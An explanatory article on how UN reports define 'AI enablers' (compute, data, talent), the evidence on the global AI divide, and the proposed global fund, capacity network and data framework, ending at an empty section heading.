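# "AI enablers": compute, data and talent in the UN's account of the AI divide

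## The UN advisory body and what it means by "AI enablers"

"AI enablers" is a United Nations term for the inputs and conditions a country needs to benefit from artificial intelligence (AI). It refers mainly to talent (people who can build AI systems or use them well), compute (the computing power those systems run on) and data. The main source for the term is a 2024 report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of experts. *Governing AI for Humanity* argues that AI's full benefits will not reach beyond "a few people in a few countries" unless enablers are in place globally. The panel used the word in at least three ways, and within a year the UN Secretary-General gave it another meaning.

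### The body and its report

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023 to recommend ways of governing AI internationally. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and worked in governments, companies, civil society and universities. Carme Artigas and James Manyika chaired it. The body published an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in December 2023 and a final report under the same title in September 2024. Between the two reports, it gathered more than 250 written submissions and held 18 "deep dives" on single topics with more than 500 experts.

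The final report is advice to the Secretary-General and to the UN's Member States, who did not negotiate it. The advisory body's members served in a personal capacity, so the text does not commit their employers or governments. It represents "a majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point.

The body's mandate included considering whether to create a new international agency for AI. It decided not to propose one for the time being and instead made seven smaller recommendations: an international scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a capacity development network, a global fund for AI, a global framework for AI training data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. The network, the fund and the data framework deal with the supply of enablers. The UN calls this kind of work capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire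 the skills, institutions and resources to do something themselves.

### Compute, training and open models

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very long list of numbers, known as parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. A program feeds the model large amounts of text or other data, has it make a prediction, measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. Each step is plain arithmetic, but training repeats it so many times that developers need specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), housed in data centres. In a footnote, the High-level Advisory Body mentions a company in the global South that spent $70 million on a single three-month training run. The body says that owning the chips rather than renting them would have cost many times less.

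Most countries do not need to train a model from scratch. They can fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller data set to adapt it to a particular language or task, at a fraction of the original cost. A university or ministry can do this on its own machines only if the developer makes the model's weights available. Anyone can download, run and adapt an open-weight model. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers through a programming interface, without access to the weights.

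In box 9 of the final report, the body treats openness as a spectrum, which is sensible because a developer can release a model's weights and still keep the training data and code private. But the box is inconsistent: one sentence describes most open-source AI models as available as programming interfaces, while the chart puts interface access and downloadable models at separate points on the scale. The difference matters to a country with little compute of its own, because a downloaded model keeps working if the supplier raises its prices or withdraws the service.

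### The AI divide and the representation gap

Neither of the Advisory Body's reports formally defines the "AI divide". Both use the phrase for the gap between countries, companies and people that can build, adapt and benefit from AI and those that cannot. The interim report describes it as part of "a larger digital and developmental divide", when more than 2.6 billion people had no internet access. It also warns of AI divides within nations, so the phrase does not refer only to the gap between rich and poor states.

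The final report also describes a "representation gap", which is easily confused with this one but concerns who takes part in making rules for AI. The High-level Advisory Body checked which countries were party to seven international AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, including the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024. Seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none. The 118 include 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African Group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia and Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western European and Others Group.

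The count of seven is partly a result of which initiatives were sampled. One is a statement by ministers of the Group of Seven (G7), so no country outside the G7 could have taken part in all of them. The figure of 118 is more reliable, though the sample excludes regional agreements and the UN's own work, such as the two General Assembly resolutions on AI of 2024.

AI capacity and participation in international rule-making don't always go together. China came second in the index of national AI capacity that the body used, yet it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and not the Seoul statement six months later. Signing a declaration also doesn't give a poorer government chips or engineers. The body therefore treats missing enablers separately, as an "implementation gap" (paragraph 80). It still connects the two problems, because its examples of regional priorities that get little space on the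 agendas of the major initiatives include access to computing power and AI capacity development. Exclusion from the rule-making may therefore help the divide persist, but the count of 118 measures only the exclusion.

### Where the term came from

One of the advisory body's five working groups was called "Opportunities and Enablers", as is a section of the interim report. In that section, the body writes that data, compute and talent now drive the development of AI, "sometimes supplemented by manual labelling labour", meaning the people who tag text and images for models to learn from. It adds that only well-resourced states and large technology companies have access to the first three (paragraph 17). The final report's lists of enablers do not include the labelling workers.

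Paragraph 20 describes enablers as "common rails" for developing and using AI, which need balancing with "guard rails" that manage its effects on society. Governance in this account includes providing enablers as well as restraining AI. The report's table of fifteen possible tasks for international institutions makes the same division, placing access to benefits, capacity-building and joint research in a separate category called "Enabling".

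The interim report was already using the word "enabler" inconsistently, though. Another of its headings is "Governance as a key enabler", which counts the guard rails themselves as an enabler. In paragraph 66 the "critical enablers" are standards for labelling and testing data, protocols for exchanging it, rules on legal liability and ways of settling disputes. Institutional function 5 proposes widening access to talent, compute and data through international cooperation, and it led directly to the final report's plans for supplying them, but its text does not use the word "enablers".

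### Three uses in the final report

The body uses the term most narrowly and clearly in paragraph 130 of its final report, which lists "three critical enablers of national AI capabilities": technical expertise, access to compute and the availability of quality data. Expertise need not mean a corps of computer scientists, but even a country that buys or borrows its AI needs people who understand what the technology can and cannot do. Access to compute means affordable access, whoever owns the machines. On data, the body is particularly concerned about what is "missing", because few usable records exist about some parts of the world.

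The body calls basic digital infrastructure, such as electricity and internet connections, a "prerequisite" for the three enablers rather than one of them (paragraph 129). The enablers also depend on one another, since compute is "of no value" without talent and data (paragraph 137). The body does not rank them consistently. It says that participation in AI's benefits depends "first and foremost" on people, but it also counts compute among the biggest barriers to entry and says that access to training data "might be the most important enabler" of a flourishing AI economy.

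Box 8, which is about funding, has a longer list: talent, compute, training data, model development and "interdisciplinary collaboration for applications". The word "including" introduces it, so even this list is open-ended. On collaboration, paragraph 128 explains that AI specialists who do not know the field they are designing for often produce systems that fail in real development settings, so a country needs its agronomists or doctors to work with its engineers.

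Elsewhere the body uses "enabler" for almost any favourable condition. It calls governance a key enabler in paragraphs 16 and 125 because, it says, governance aligns incentives and builds trust. The "missing enablers" in box 11 range from poor infrastructure to a lack of domestic policy and international governance. That box reports a survey in which experts rated thirteen factors that might make it harder for poorer countries to use AI, including the emigration of trained people and weak partnerships between government and business. The survey question did not mention enablers. The body added the word afterwards, which reclassified infrastructure from a prerequisite to an enabler.

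If "enabler" is used this loosely, to mean anything whose absence holds a country back, then the claim that missing enablers cause the AI divide is true by definition and gives no guidance on what to do. The claim is informative only when the list of enablers is fixed in advance, as in paragraph 130. Researchers can then ask whether countries that lack talent, compute and data fall behind for that reason or for another.

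### Whether finance is an enabler

Neither of the advisory body's reports lists finance as an enabler alongside talent, compute and data, though it often appears as a fourth item elsewhere. In the final report, money is the means of supplying enablers. Box 8 describes funding that would "target AI capacity across all AI enablers", and recommendation 5 proposes a global fund that would collect contributions in cash and in kind and use them to provide access to enablers. The distinction is clearest in paragraphs 80 and 81, which describe missing enablers as one implementation gap and the absence of a dedicated fund as "another". None of the thirteen factors in the expert survey is a shortage of money.

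The confusion probably comes from paragraph 15, the only paragraph under the heading "Key enablers for harnessing AI for humanity". It contains only funding figures. For example, only 10 per cent of grants for AI projects serving the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs, the 17 goals UN members adopted for 2030) went to organisations in low- or middle-income countries. In the interim report, the same heading introduced the discussion of data, compute and talent. The final report kept the heading but moved that discussion about thirty pages later, so a reader who stops at paragraph 15 could reasonably conclude that the key enabler is money. Two other passages come close to calling finance an AI enabler. A footnote in the final report calls foreign direct investment an enabler of long-term development in general, and the interim report lists financing among the ways to overcome barriers to using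 AI against climate change.

Finance is worth keeping separate from compute, data and talent because money does not reliably secure them, and a combined list would obscure this. The final report refers to compute that "even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire", and a scholarship adds little to a country's talent if the graduate emigrates. There is a case for counting finance as a fourth enabler, since a government that cannot pay for chips, salaries or surveys will lack the other three, and its lack of money looks like the deeper cause. The body itself grants that fiscal constraints limit many countries' use of AI.

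### The change of terms in 2025

*Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966), the Secretary-General's July 2025 report to the General Assembly, changed the vocabulary. Paragraph 6 divides what countries need into two "interdependent" areas. "AI foundations" include compute, data sets, AI models, and digital literacy and AI skills across society. "AI enablers" include coherent national AI strategies and international cooperation.

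The Secretary-General's report uses "foundations" for everything that paragraph 130 of the 2024 report called an enabler, and also for models and the energy supply and internet connections that go with compute. It keeps "enablers" for policy and cooperation, which were at the edge of the word's earlier meaning. The new grouping is an improvement because it separates what a country must acquire or build from what its government must decide and negotiate. But the Secretary-General changed the terms without comment, in a report that openly builds on the advisory body's proposal for a fund, and readers comparing the two documents can easily miss the change.

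A reader who finds "AI enablers" in a UN text should therefore check its date, then look for a list after the term. If the list includes compute, the text follows the usage of 2024. If compute appears under "foundations", the enablers are strategies and cooperation. If there is no list, the term may mean little more than favourable circumstances. The reader should also check whether AI is itself the enabler. Box 11 of the 2024 report, for example, cites a study that found AI could help achieve 134 SDG targets. The United Nations report of 2025 uses "AI-enabled" for a tier of countries that already use AI widely.

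Whether a country has an AI enabler can depend on which definition is used. In 2024, 59 per cent of Member States and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, according to the Secretary-General's figures. These countries all lack an enabler under the 2025 definition, even if they have many engineers and data centres. A country that has published a strategy but has no access to compute has an enabler under the 2025 definition but lacks one under the 2024 definition.

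## Compute, data and talent as explanations of the AI divide

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence makes its case for supplying enablers across paragraphs 124 to 160 of the final report and never sets it out in one place. Its argument has four premises:

1. Benefiting from AI depends largely on access to talent, compute and data (paragraph 125).
2. Countries hold these very unevenly (paragraphs 134 and 139).
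3. Markets alone will not correct this (paragraphs 124, 156 and 157).
4. One enabler is of little use without the others, so governments and donors should supply them together (paragraphs 137 and 150).

There is strong evidence that compute is unevenly distributed, and less evidence that talent and data are. The other premises need more qualification, mainly because countries can get some benefits from AI without the means to build it.

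### Talent and data

The advisory body says in paragraph 131 that a country needs capable people whether its technology is "bought, borrowed or built". A health ministry that licenses a diagnostic tool still needs someone who can tell when the tool is wrong. The body wants this capacity mainly in the public sector, but also in universities, business and civil society. It gives no figures for where AI specialists live or work. Its one number on talent is about workers in general, a forecast that Africans will make up a third of the world's workforce by 2050 (paragraph 133). The claim that talent is unevenly distributed therefore rests on expert opinion.

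The body distinguishes three problems with data (paragraph 139). Misuse is harmful use of data, such as an invasion of privacy. Missed use is a failure to exploit existing data sets. Missing data are records that nobody has collected, a problem in "large portions of the globe that are data poor". Privacy law can address misuse and sharing agreements can address missed use, but for missing data somebody has to pay for surveys, sensors or digitisation. Collecting more records about poor people also creates more data that others can misuse. But people without birth records or a history of financial transactions may be unable to get credit or government benefits (paragraph 141). The body expects artificially generated data to fill only part of the gap.

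The UN body's main example of missing data is health care. It says that around half of the leading data sets come from a dozen organisations, of which one is in Europe, one is in Asia and the rest are in North America. This is weak evidence of missing data, because it counts the organisations that compiled the data sets, not the patients left out of them. The footnote also cites the 2022 *Internet Health Report*, which covers the state of the internet, not medicine, so the figure may describe AI data sets in general. Agriculture is a better example. Useful farming models need data on climate, soil and crop management together, and many places collect little of it, although the body gives no numbers.

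### The claim about the top 100 clusters

The body says in paragraph 134 that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters "capable of training large AI models" is in a developing country, and that only one African country has a cluster in the top 300. The figures come from TOP500, a supercomputer ranking published every June and November. In footnote 38 the body admits that the ranking is only a proxy because most of these clusters have no GPUs and are of limited use for advanced AI, which contradicts the main text's description of them as capable of training large models.

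The claim is also wrong about the ranking itself. Pégaso, a supercomputer owned by the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, ranked 44th in November 2023 and 70th in a 2024 list, according to BNamericas' *Spotlight*. It was therefore in the top 100 in June 2024, when the body was preparing its report. China's Sunway TaihuLight was also in the top 100 then, and TOP500 (2024) still ranked it 15th in November 2024.

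The claim would still fail if China were not counted as a developing country, because Brazil is also a counterexample. Excluding China would also be inconsistent, because although the body does not define "developing country", in footnote 6 it quotes an analysis by the consultancy McKinsey that counts China as one.

The gap in computing power is real. The fastest supercomputer in June 2024 was Frontier in Tennessee. TOP500's *Highlights* (2024) lists it at 1.206 exaflop/s, or about 1.2 billion billion operations per second, roughly 60 times Pégaso's speed. Latin America had ten of the 500 machines on the list, nine of them in Brazil.

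TOP500 has since become a worse guide to the AI divide. It depends on what owners choose to submit, and Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* notes that even China's official list may understate the country's capacity. In June 2026 LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, took first place at 2.198 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), which mention custom processors but no GPUs. If China counts as developing, the fastest listed supercomputer is now in a developing country, but a university in Malawi is no better off for it.

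### Where AI compute is now

Cloud data centres are a better measure, because most developers rent their compute. In 2025 Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, researchers at Oxford, published a census of the "cloud regions" (clusters of large, linked data centres) of nine American, Chinese and European providers. They found 225 regions, as ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported, and 132 of these, in only 33 countries, had AI chips. Nine of those countries had chips suited to running models but not to training them. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The census leaves out smaller local providers and counts a region with a few chips the same as one with many thousands.

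Estimates of total capacity show a similar imbalance, though companies do not publish exact locations. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts roughly half of the world's data-centre capacity in the United States and much of the rest in China. Low- and middle-income countries hold 23 per cent, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). China is a middle-income country, so the others' share must be much smaller. The pattern looks likely to last. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026), North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region account for over 90 per cent of the AI computing capacity projected for leading firms.

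Parts of Asia, however, don't fit a simple division between rich and poor countries. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists cloud regions run by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle in India. The first three have also opened or announced regions in Indonesia, and Amazon and Microsoft have done so in Malaysia. Some of these regions may have no AI chips, since 93 of the 225 regions in the Oxford census had none. Even so, the shortage now looks most severe in Africa and much of South America, and "developing countries" is too broad a label for the places it affects most.

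### Whether missing enablers cause the divide

Uneven distribution does not prove that a lack of enablers is what holds countries back. For that the advisory body relies mostly on the expert survey in box 11. Respondents rated each of the thirteen possible barriers for poorer countries from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important), and figure 16 gives these averages:

| Factor | Average rating |
|---|---|
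| Poorer technological or communications infrastructure | 4.46 |
| Less access to compute | 4.44 |
| Less ability to train people to develop new models | 4.38 |
| Less ability to keep trained people ("brain drain") | 4.37 |
| Less ability to train people to apply existing models | 4.30 |
| More difficulty collecting new data | 4.28 |
| Less access to existing data sets | 4.17 |
| Less access to existing models | 3.93 |
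| Less ability to combine fragmented data | 3.91 |
| Lack of partnership between domestic actors | 3.86 |
| Lack of partnership with regional or international actors | 3.80 |
| Lack of effective domestic policy | 3.77 |
| Lack of international governance or standards | 3.71 |

Infrastructure, compute, talent and data take the top seven places, which fits the body's list of enablers and its description of basic infrastructure as a "prerequisite". Governance, which the body elsewhere calls a key enabler, comes last.

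The poll was small, though, with 121 responses. The UN had invited over 1,000 people in August 2024, largely from its own networks and those of the advisory body. Only the 78 respondents who reported specific knowledge of poorer countries could answer this question, and each factor received between 69 and 72 ratings. With so few answers, the difference between 4.46 and 4.44 is not meaningful, but a difference of more than half a point is harder to attribute to chance.

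The results are the opinions of a group of informed people, so they cannot show what would happen if a country acquired more compute. Respondents also had to choose from a ready-made list that left out the structure of a country's economy and the market power of its suppliers. Rethink Priorities' *Enabling AI for Good*, based partly on 13 expert interviews, lists 60 possible barriers to AI projects in low- and middle-income countries.

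Economic structure is a serious rival explanation. The OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) argues that poorer countries risk gaining less from AI mainly because they have few knowledge-intensive services, such as finance or software, where most of the gains occur. It treats poor digital infrastructure and low skills as additional barriers. If this is right, a mainly agricultural country could obtain all three enablers and still benefit less than a country with many knowledge-intensive services.

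Other organisations name some of the same inputs as the UN but group them differently. In its *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, the World Bank names four: connectivity, compute, context (training data, models and applications) and competency (digital skills). Brookings (2026) treats talent and governance as enablers that apply to every layer of the technology, from minerals and energy to applications.

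The World Bank is right to treat connectivity as a separate factor. In high-income countries 93 per cent of people use the internet, compared with 54 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 27 per cent in low-income ones. Most people in the poorest countries lack an internet connection, so they cannot use AI no matter where the chips are located. The bank finds that, among people who are online, AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did, but those in developing countries use it less often and less effectively than those in advanced economies.

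### Markets and joint supply

The advisory body distrusts markets because investment "will chase profits" and neglect uses that have social value but few paying customers. Its best evidence is the McKinsey analysis of 9,000 companies working on the SDGs, in which developing countries other than China had 7 per cent of the companies and 3 per cent of the funding.

Commercial firms have widened access more than this suggests. They opened cloud regions in India and Indonesia, and the World Bank attributes AI's quick spread partly to cheap open-source tools and the ease of switching providers. The body acknowledges that competition may diversify the supply of chips (paragraph 135). Markets are least likely to provide things that are hard to charge for, such as crop data from poor districts or training for teachers. The body's third premise is more convincing for such data and training than for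 compute.

Compute, data and talent do depend on one another, but the UN body goes further than its evidence when it concludes from this that an "all-at-once, holistic strategy" is better than pursuing them one at a time (paragraph 150). Such a strategy makes sense for a country that lacks all three. A country with good engineers but few chips mostly needs chips, and a programme that supplies all three at once will spend part of its budget on what the country already has.

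The World Bank advises the least-prepared countries to improve electricity, broadband and basic digital skills, and to rely mostly on foreign data centres and existing models. It suggests domestic data centres for countries in the middle group and specialised AI data centres only for the most advanced. The advisory body's remark that compute can sit idle or go out of date quickly (paragraph 136) supports this order, because chips lose value while a country lacks people who can use them.

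### Access without domestic compute

A country that can rent compute abroad or download an open-weight model may not need its own chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty over it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* warns that sovereignty must not become "an excuse for avoiding frontier AI". This objection is compatible with the UN's premise, since the advisory body asks for access to compute rather than ownership. But it weakens the statistic about the top 100 clusters, which shows where machines are but not who can use them.

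A trial in Sierra Leone illustrates how much a country can gain this way. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial, which enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, half of the classes were randomly assigned to use Google's Gemini tutor in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, while the others had ordinary lessons. An outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used the tutor.

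Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. The students benefited from AI without any domestic AI compute, since Sierra Leone has none of the AI-equipped cloud regions in the Oxford census and the models ran on Google's servers.

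They benefited with enablers in place, however. Teachers had five to six hours of training and prepared their own lessons around the tutor. Students worked in pairs on tablets or desktop computers, and each school had a monitor who charged the devices and helped with faults. The Gates Foundation and Google's philanthropic arm supported the work. The comparison classes continued with standard teaching, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the AI model from that of the devices and the pair work.

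Stronger students also gained most, with the effect rising by about 0.2 for each standard deviation in starting score. Better access may therefore narrow the gap between countries while widening the gap within classrooms. Google & Fab AI suspect that the main barriers for weaker students are motivation, digital literacy and reading ability, and a local data centre would not remove any of these.

One good reply to the case for relying on access is that it creates dependence. CSET's *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains* warns that foreign companies' services can be "conditioned, restricted, or revoked" when geopolitics shift. Users have little control even when relations are good. About two-thirds of the way through the trial, Google replaced one Gemini model with a newer one on its own schedule, though the change may well have helped the students.

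A tutor may also work less well in a language with little training data. The researchers tested the students' reading at the start in English, which has more digital text than almost any other language. Where text is scarce, renting more chips does not supply it. Speakers of the language have to collect it and check the model's answers.

Open-weight models solve only part of this. A ministry that downloads one no longer depends on its developer, but still needs chips to run the model. If it rents them from a foreign cloud company, it depends on that company instead. In the survey of barriers, experts rated lack of access to compute half a point higher than lack of access to existing models, which suggests that they saw compute as the harder problem.

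### Ownership and market power

A list of inputs also leaves out who owns them. A government that bought American chips, attracted an American cloud provider and trained engineers to work with both would have compute and talent, but foreign companies would still set the prices and terms of use. The World Bank expects those who produce and own AI to capture most of the gains, and says that the more digitally mature developing countries "cannot afford to be only passive consumers".

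The Oxford researchers found AI-equipped cloud regions in 33 countries, but only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had regions run by domestic companies, ITPro reported. Most of the chips came from one American company, Nvidia.

Suppliers have responded to the demand for independence by selling what Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* calls "sovereignty as a service". Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It finds that these products can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data but often only change the form of a country's dependence.

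The advisory body itself describes wealth and decision-making as concentrated "among a handful of private AI developers and deployers" (paragraph 40). In a poll it commissioned of 348 experts, 74 per cent were concerned or very concerned about inequalities arising from control and ownership of AI. Yet its other survey did not include ownership among its thirteen barriers.

In paragraph 158, the body argues that wider access to infrastructure for developing and testing models would help address concerns about the "disproportionate power" of a few technology companies. But this concentration of power may also be a reason enablers are scarce. If a few firms control the chips, the cloud services and the exclusive contracts for data, they can keep prices high, and much of the public money spent on access will go to them. The usual remedy is competition law, which the body leaves to national and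 regional authorities (paragraph 172).

But full ownership is an unrealistic standard, since even the United States relies on Taiwan to manufacture most of its advanced AI chips. Brookings recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependence at each layer of the technology, uses several suppliers and insists on technical standards that let it move its data and software between them. For a small country, being able to change suppliers may be more useful than owning a data centre.

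## From missing enablers to a network, a fund and a data framework

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence discusses how to supply talent, compute and data to countries that lack them in paragraphs 143 to 177 of its final report. It argues that advanced economies have "both the capability and duty" to help build AI capacity elsewhere, and proposes a network of centres, a global fund and a framework for sharing data.

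Describing the problem as a shortage favours remedies that increase supply. A government that blamed the AI divide on the market power of a few companies would probably start with competition law, and one that blamed emigration might look at wages. The body acknowledges the limits of increasing supply, saying that it approaches the fund "with humility", given the market forces that shape access to talent and compute (paragraph 157).

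### Who would give what to whom

The capacity development network (recommendation 4) would link centres affiliated with the UN, ideally one or two in each region. The centres would provide trainers, computing time and training data to researchers and social entrepreneurs with local public-interest projects, and teach public officials how to govern AI. The plan includes online courses, fellowships and "sandboxes" (controlled settings for testing a system before the public uses it). The proposed AI office in the UN Secretariat would connect the centres and help broker access to compute.

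The body suggests that centres share existing machines by the hour, since some machines stand unused. It does not want one large UN data centre. Its model is a "distributed-CERN", after the European physics laboratory that pools its members' money, talent and equipment.

The global fund for AI (recommendation 5) would pay for much of this. Governments, companies and foundations would give money or in-kind contributions such as computing credits. The board would include governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies. The fund would channel resources through the network. It would provide shared compute to AI developers from countries that have too little and cannot buy more. It would also support data sets, testing tools and a repository of models.

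The global AI data framework (recommendation 6) would change rules rather than provide money or equipment. An agency such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model laws, would start a process to agree on definitions, standards for recording where training data came from, and model contracts for sharing data across borders. The results need not be binding and would create no new rights over data. The body compares the current market to a "wild west", in which some companies grab what data they can and others sign exclusive contracts. It also concedes that few earlier proposals for wider data-sharing have materialised (paragraph 167).

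### A farming adviser in a local language

Box 13 lists possible uses of the fund, including small models for training farmers in their own language, a sandbox for fine-tuning open models, and data sets that no company has a reason to compile. One project could need all of these. For example, a university team of engineers and agronomists might want to adapt an open-weight model so that smallholders can ask about pests and planting dates in their own language.

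The team would start with data. Suppose the agriculture ministry holds crop records, a farmers' cooperative holds data on its members' yields, and hardly anyone has written about farming in the language. Under recommendation 6, the team could use a model contract with the ministry instead of paying lawyers to draft one. The cooperative might prefer a data trust, in which trustees control access on terms that the members set (box 14). The members could allow their data to be used for farming advice but not by lenders. Neither arrangement creates new data, so the team would also ask the fund to pay for recording and transcribing native speakers.

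To get compute, the team would apply to the nearest centre in the network, which might arrange time on GPUs in another country. The fund would cover most of the cost or match the team with donated credits, and the team would pay a modest usage fee towards maintenance. Agronomists and farmers would then test the model's answers in a sandbox, because bad advice about a pesticide could ruin a farmer's harvest.

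Recommendation 5 offers compute for training and fine-tuning, but the body does not explain who would pay to keep a successful AI adviser answering questions every day for years. Farmers would also need phones, electricity and a signal, which are not on the fund's list.

Projects like this can work. In November 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI pointed to documented benefits from AI applications built for specific tasks in health and agriculture, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The panel also found that AI systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, so the team could not assume that its chosen model already worked well in the farmers' language.

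### What a floor promises

The body wants the fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". It describes that minimum in paragraph 164 as enough capacity for a country to understand what AI could do for its development, adapt and build models for local needs, and join international projects. This would be enough for the farming team, but a national laboratory competing with the leading AI companies would need far more, and the body rules out any guarantee of compute on that scale in paragraph 159. It adds that the answer "may not always be more compute" and that there may be better ways to use existing machines.

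The fund could therefore meet its aim while the divide grows, for example if the poorest countries reached the minimum while the richest multiplied their capacity by ten. The minimum would also have to rise, because chips that are adequate today may be of little use in five years. No country would have a legal claim to the minimum, since the fund could distribute only what donors chose to give.

It is still a reasonable aim. Equal compute is out of reach for almost every country, and many useful applications don't require it.

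### The estimated cost

In Box 8, the body estimates the cost at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies. It calls the figures "indicative" and does not show how it reached them. It notes that they are less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023.

These are large sums for a UN fund, however. The Joint SDG Fund, which pays for UN work on all 17 goals, received $57.7 million from about 16 donors in 2023. The AI fund would need about 6 to 17 times as much each year, though some of it would come as donated services.

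The Joint SDG Fund could not easily finance AI capacity itself. It gives money only to UN entities, does not pay for cross-border projects, and had financed one project, worth $250,000, under its digital policy stream. By contrast, the World Bank's Digital Development Partnership had invested $10.7 billion across more than 80 countries by the end of 2022, mainly in broadband, public digital systems and data. Donors evidently pay for digital development on a large scale, but they had no comparable fund for AI capacity.

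### The Global Digital Compact and the 2025 financing report

Member States cautiously took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024. They asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the advisory body's proposal into account, but did not create a fund, as the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* records. The same page marks the milestone "Completed" because the Secretary-General submitted a report, a step that required no financial contributions.

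That United Nations report, A/79/966 of July 2025, calls compute, data, models and skills "AI foundations" instead of enablers. It sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity and matches them with likely sources of finance:

| Tier | Typical situation | Likely finance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Usually no national strategy; unreliable power and internet; very few specialists | Domestic revenue, philanthropy or aid |
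| 1: AI experimenters | Basic compute in universities or government; early pilots | Domestic revenue, philanthropy or aid |
| 2: AI ready | Mid-sized computing clusters; emerging start-ups | Philanthropy combined with development banks and public-private partnerships |
| 3: AI-enabled | Wide use of AI; national computing platforms and advanced cloud access | Philanthropy combined with development banks and public-private partnerships |
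| 4: AI developers | Large domestic compute; companies that train foundation models | Private equity and debt |

Many of the least developed countries probably belong in tier 0, because most of them had no national AI strategy in 2024. But a strategy is a weak sign of progress, and the Secretary-General concedes that many countries with one have no clear plan to carry it out.

To leave tier 0, a country needs what the Secretary-General calls a "minimum irreducible" AI capacity. This expands on the advisory body's floor, and includes a minimum of skills, compute, data and models, together with a national strategy and international collaboration. He expects the capacity to be similar in scale across countries at first, but does not say how many chips or trained people it requires. Without those numbers, it will be hard to tell when a country has reached the floor. That matters because he also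 suggests that the fund could close once it has met its goals.

He estimates that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. Voluntary gifts from governments and foundations would provide the core funding. He also suggests several less conventional sources:

- **Donations from technology platforms.** Companies would give 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions. The Secretary-General cites the airline ticket charge behind Unitaid, a global health initiative, but that charge has raised a little over $2.5 billion since 2006, and he wants a similar sum within a few years.
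- **AI development bonds.** Investors would provide money at once, and donor governments would repay them over many years. Vaccine bonds of this kind nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in its first five years. The Secretary-General thinks that AI bonds would suit data centres, but chips may be obsolete long before donors have finished paying for them. The bonds seem better suited to training and data collection.
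- **Debt swaps.** Creditors would cancel some of a country's debt if it spent an equivalent amount on AI capacity. This helps only countries whose creditors agree, and it commits their governments to AI when they may have more urgent uses for the money.

The Secretary-General also considers small contributions from cryptocurrency exchanges and joint financing with development banks. On the spending side, he proposes grants that depend on results and a platform where donors could coordinate their projects.

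### The fund in 2026

Soon after submitting the report, António Guterres announced consultations on setting up the fund, according to a United Nations transcript. In February 2026, he said in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, "Our target is 3 billion US dollars." He did not say whether he meant a total or a yearly sum.

The $3 billion is most likely a total. It matches the top of the range in Guterres's 2025 report, where it was an initial commitment for two to four years of work, and UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) gives it as the size of the fund. Spread over two to four years, it would be $750 million to $1.5 billion a year, near or above the top of the advisory body's estimate.

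If the fund were divided equally among the 92 Member States that the UN counts as least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing countries, each would get about $33 million. That is less than half of what one company in the global South spent on the three-month training run that the advisory body mentions. It could pay for a small national centre and several projects like the farming adviser, but not for training a leading model.

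In July 2026, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). On 23 November he spoke at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. allAfrica (2026), which carried the UN's account of the summit, described the fund as something he "has proposed".

The summit's final document urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed shared regional pools of GPUs to give countries a basic level of computing power. This proposal is similar to the shared compute in recommendations 4 and 5.

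### The network in 2026

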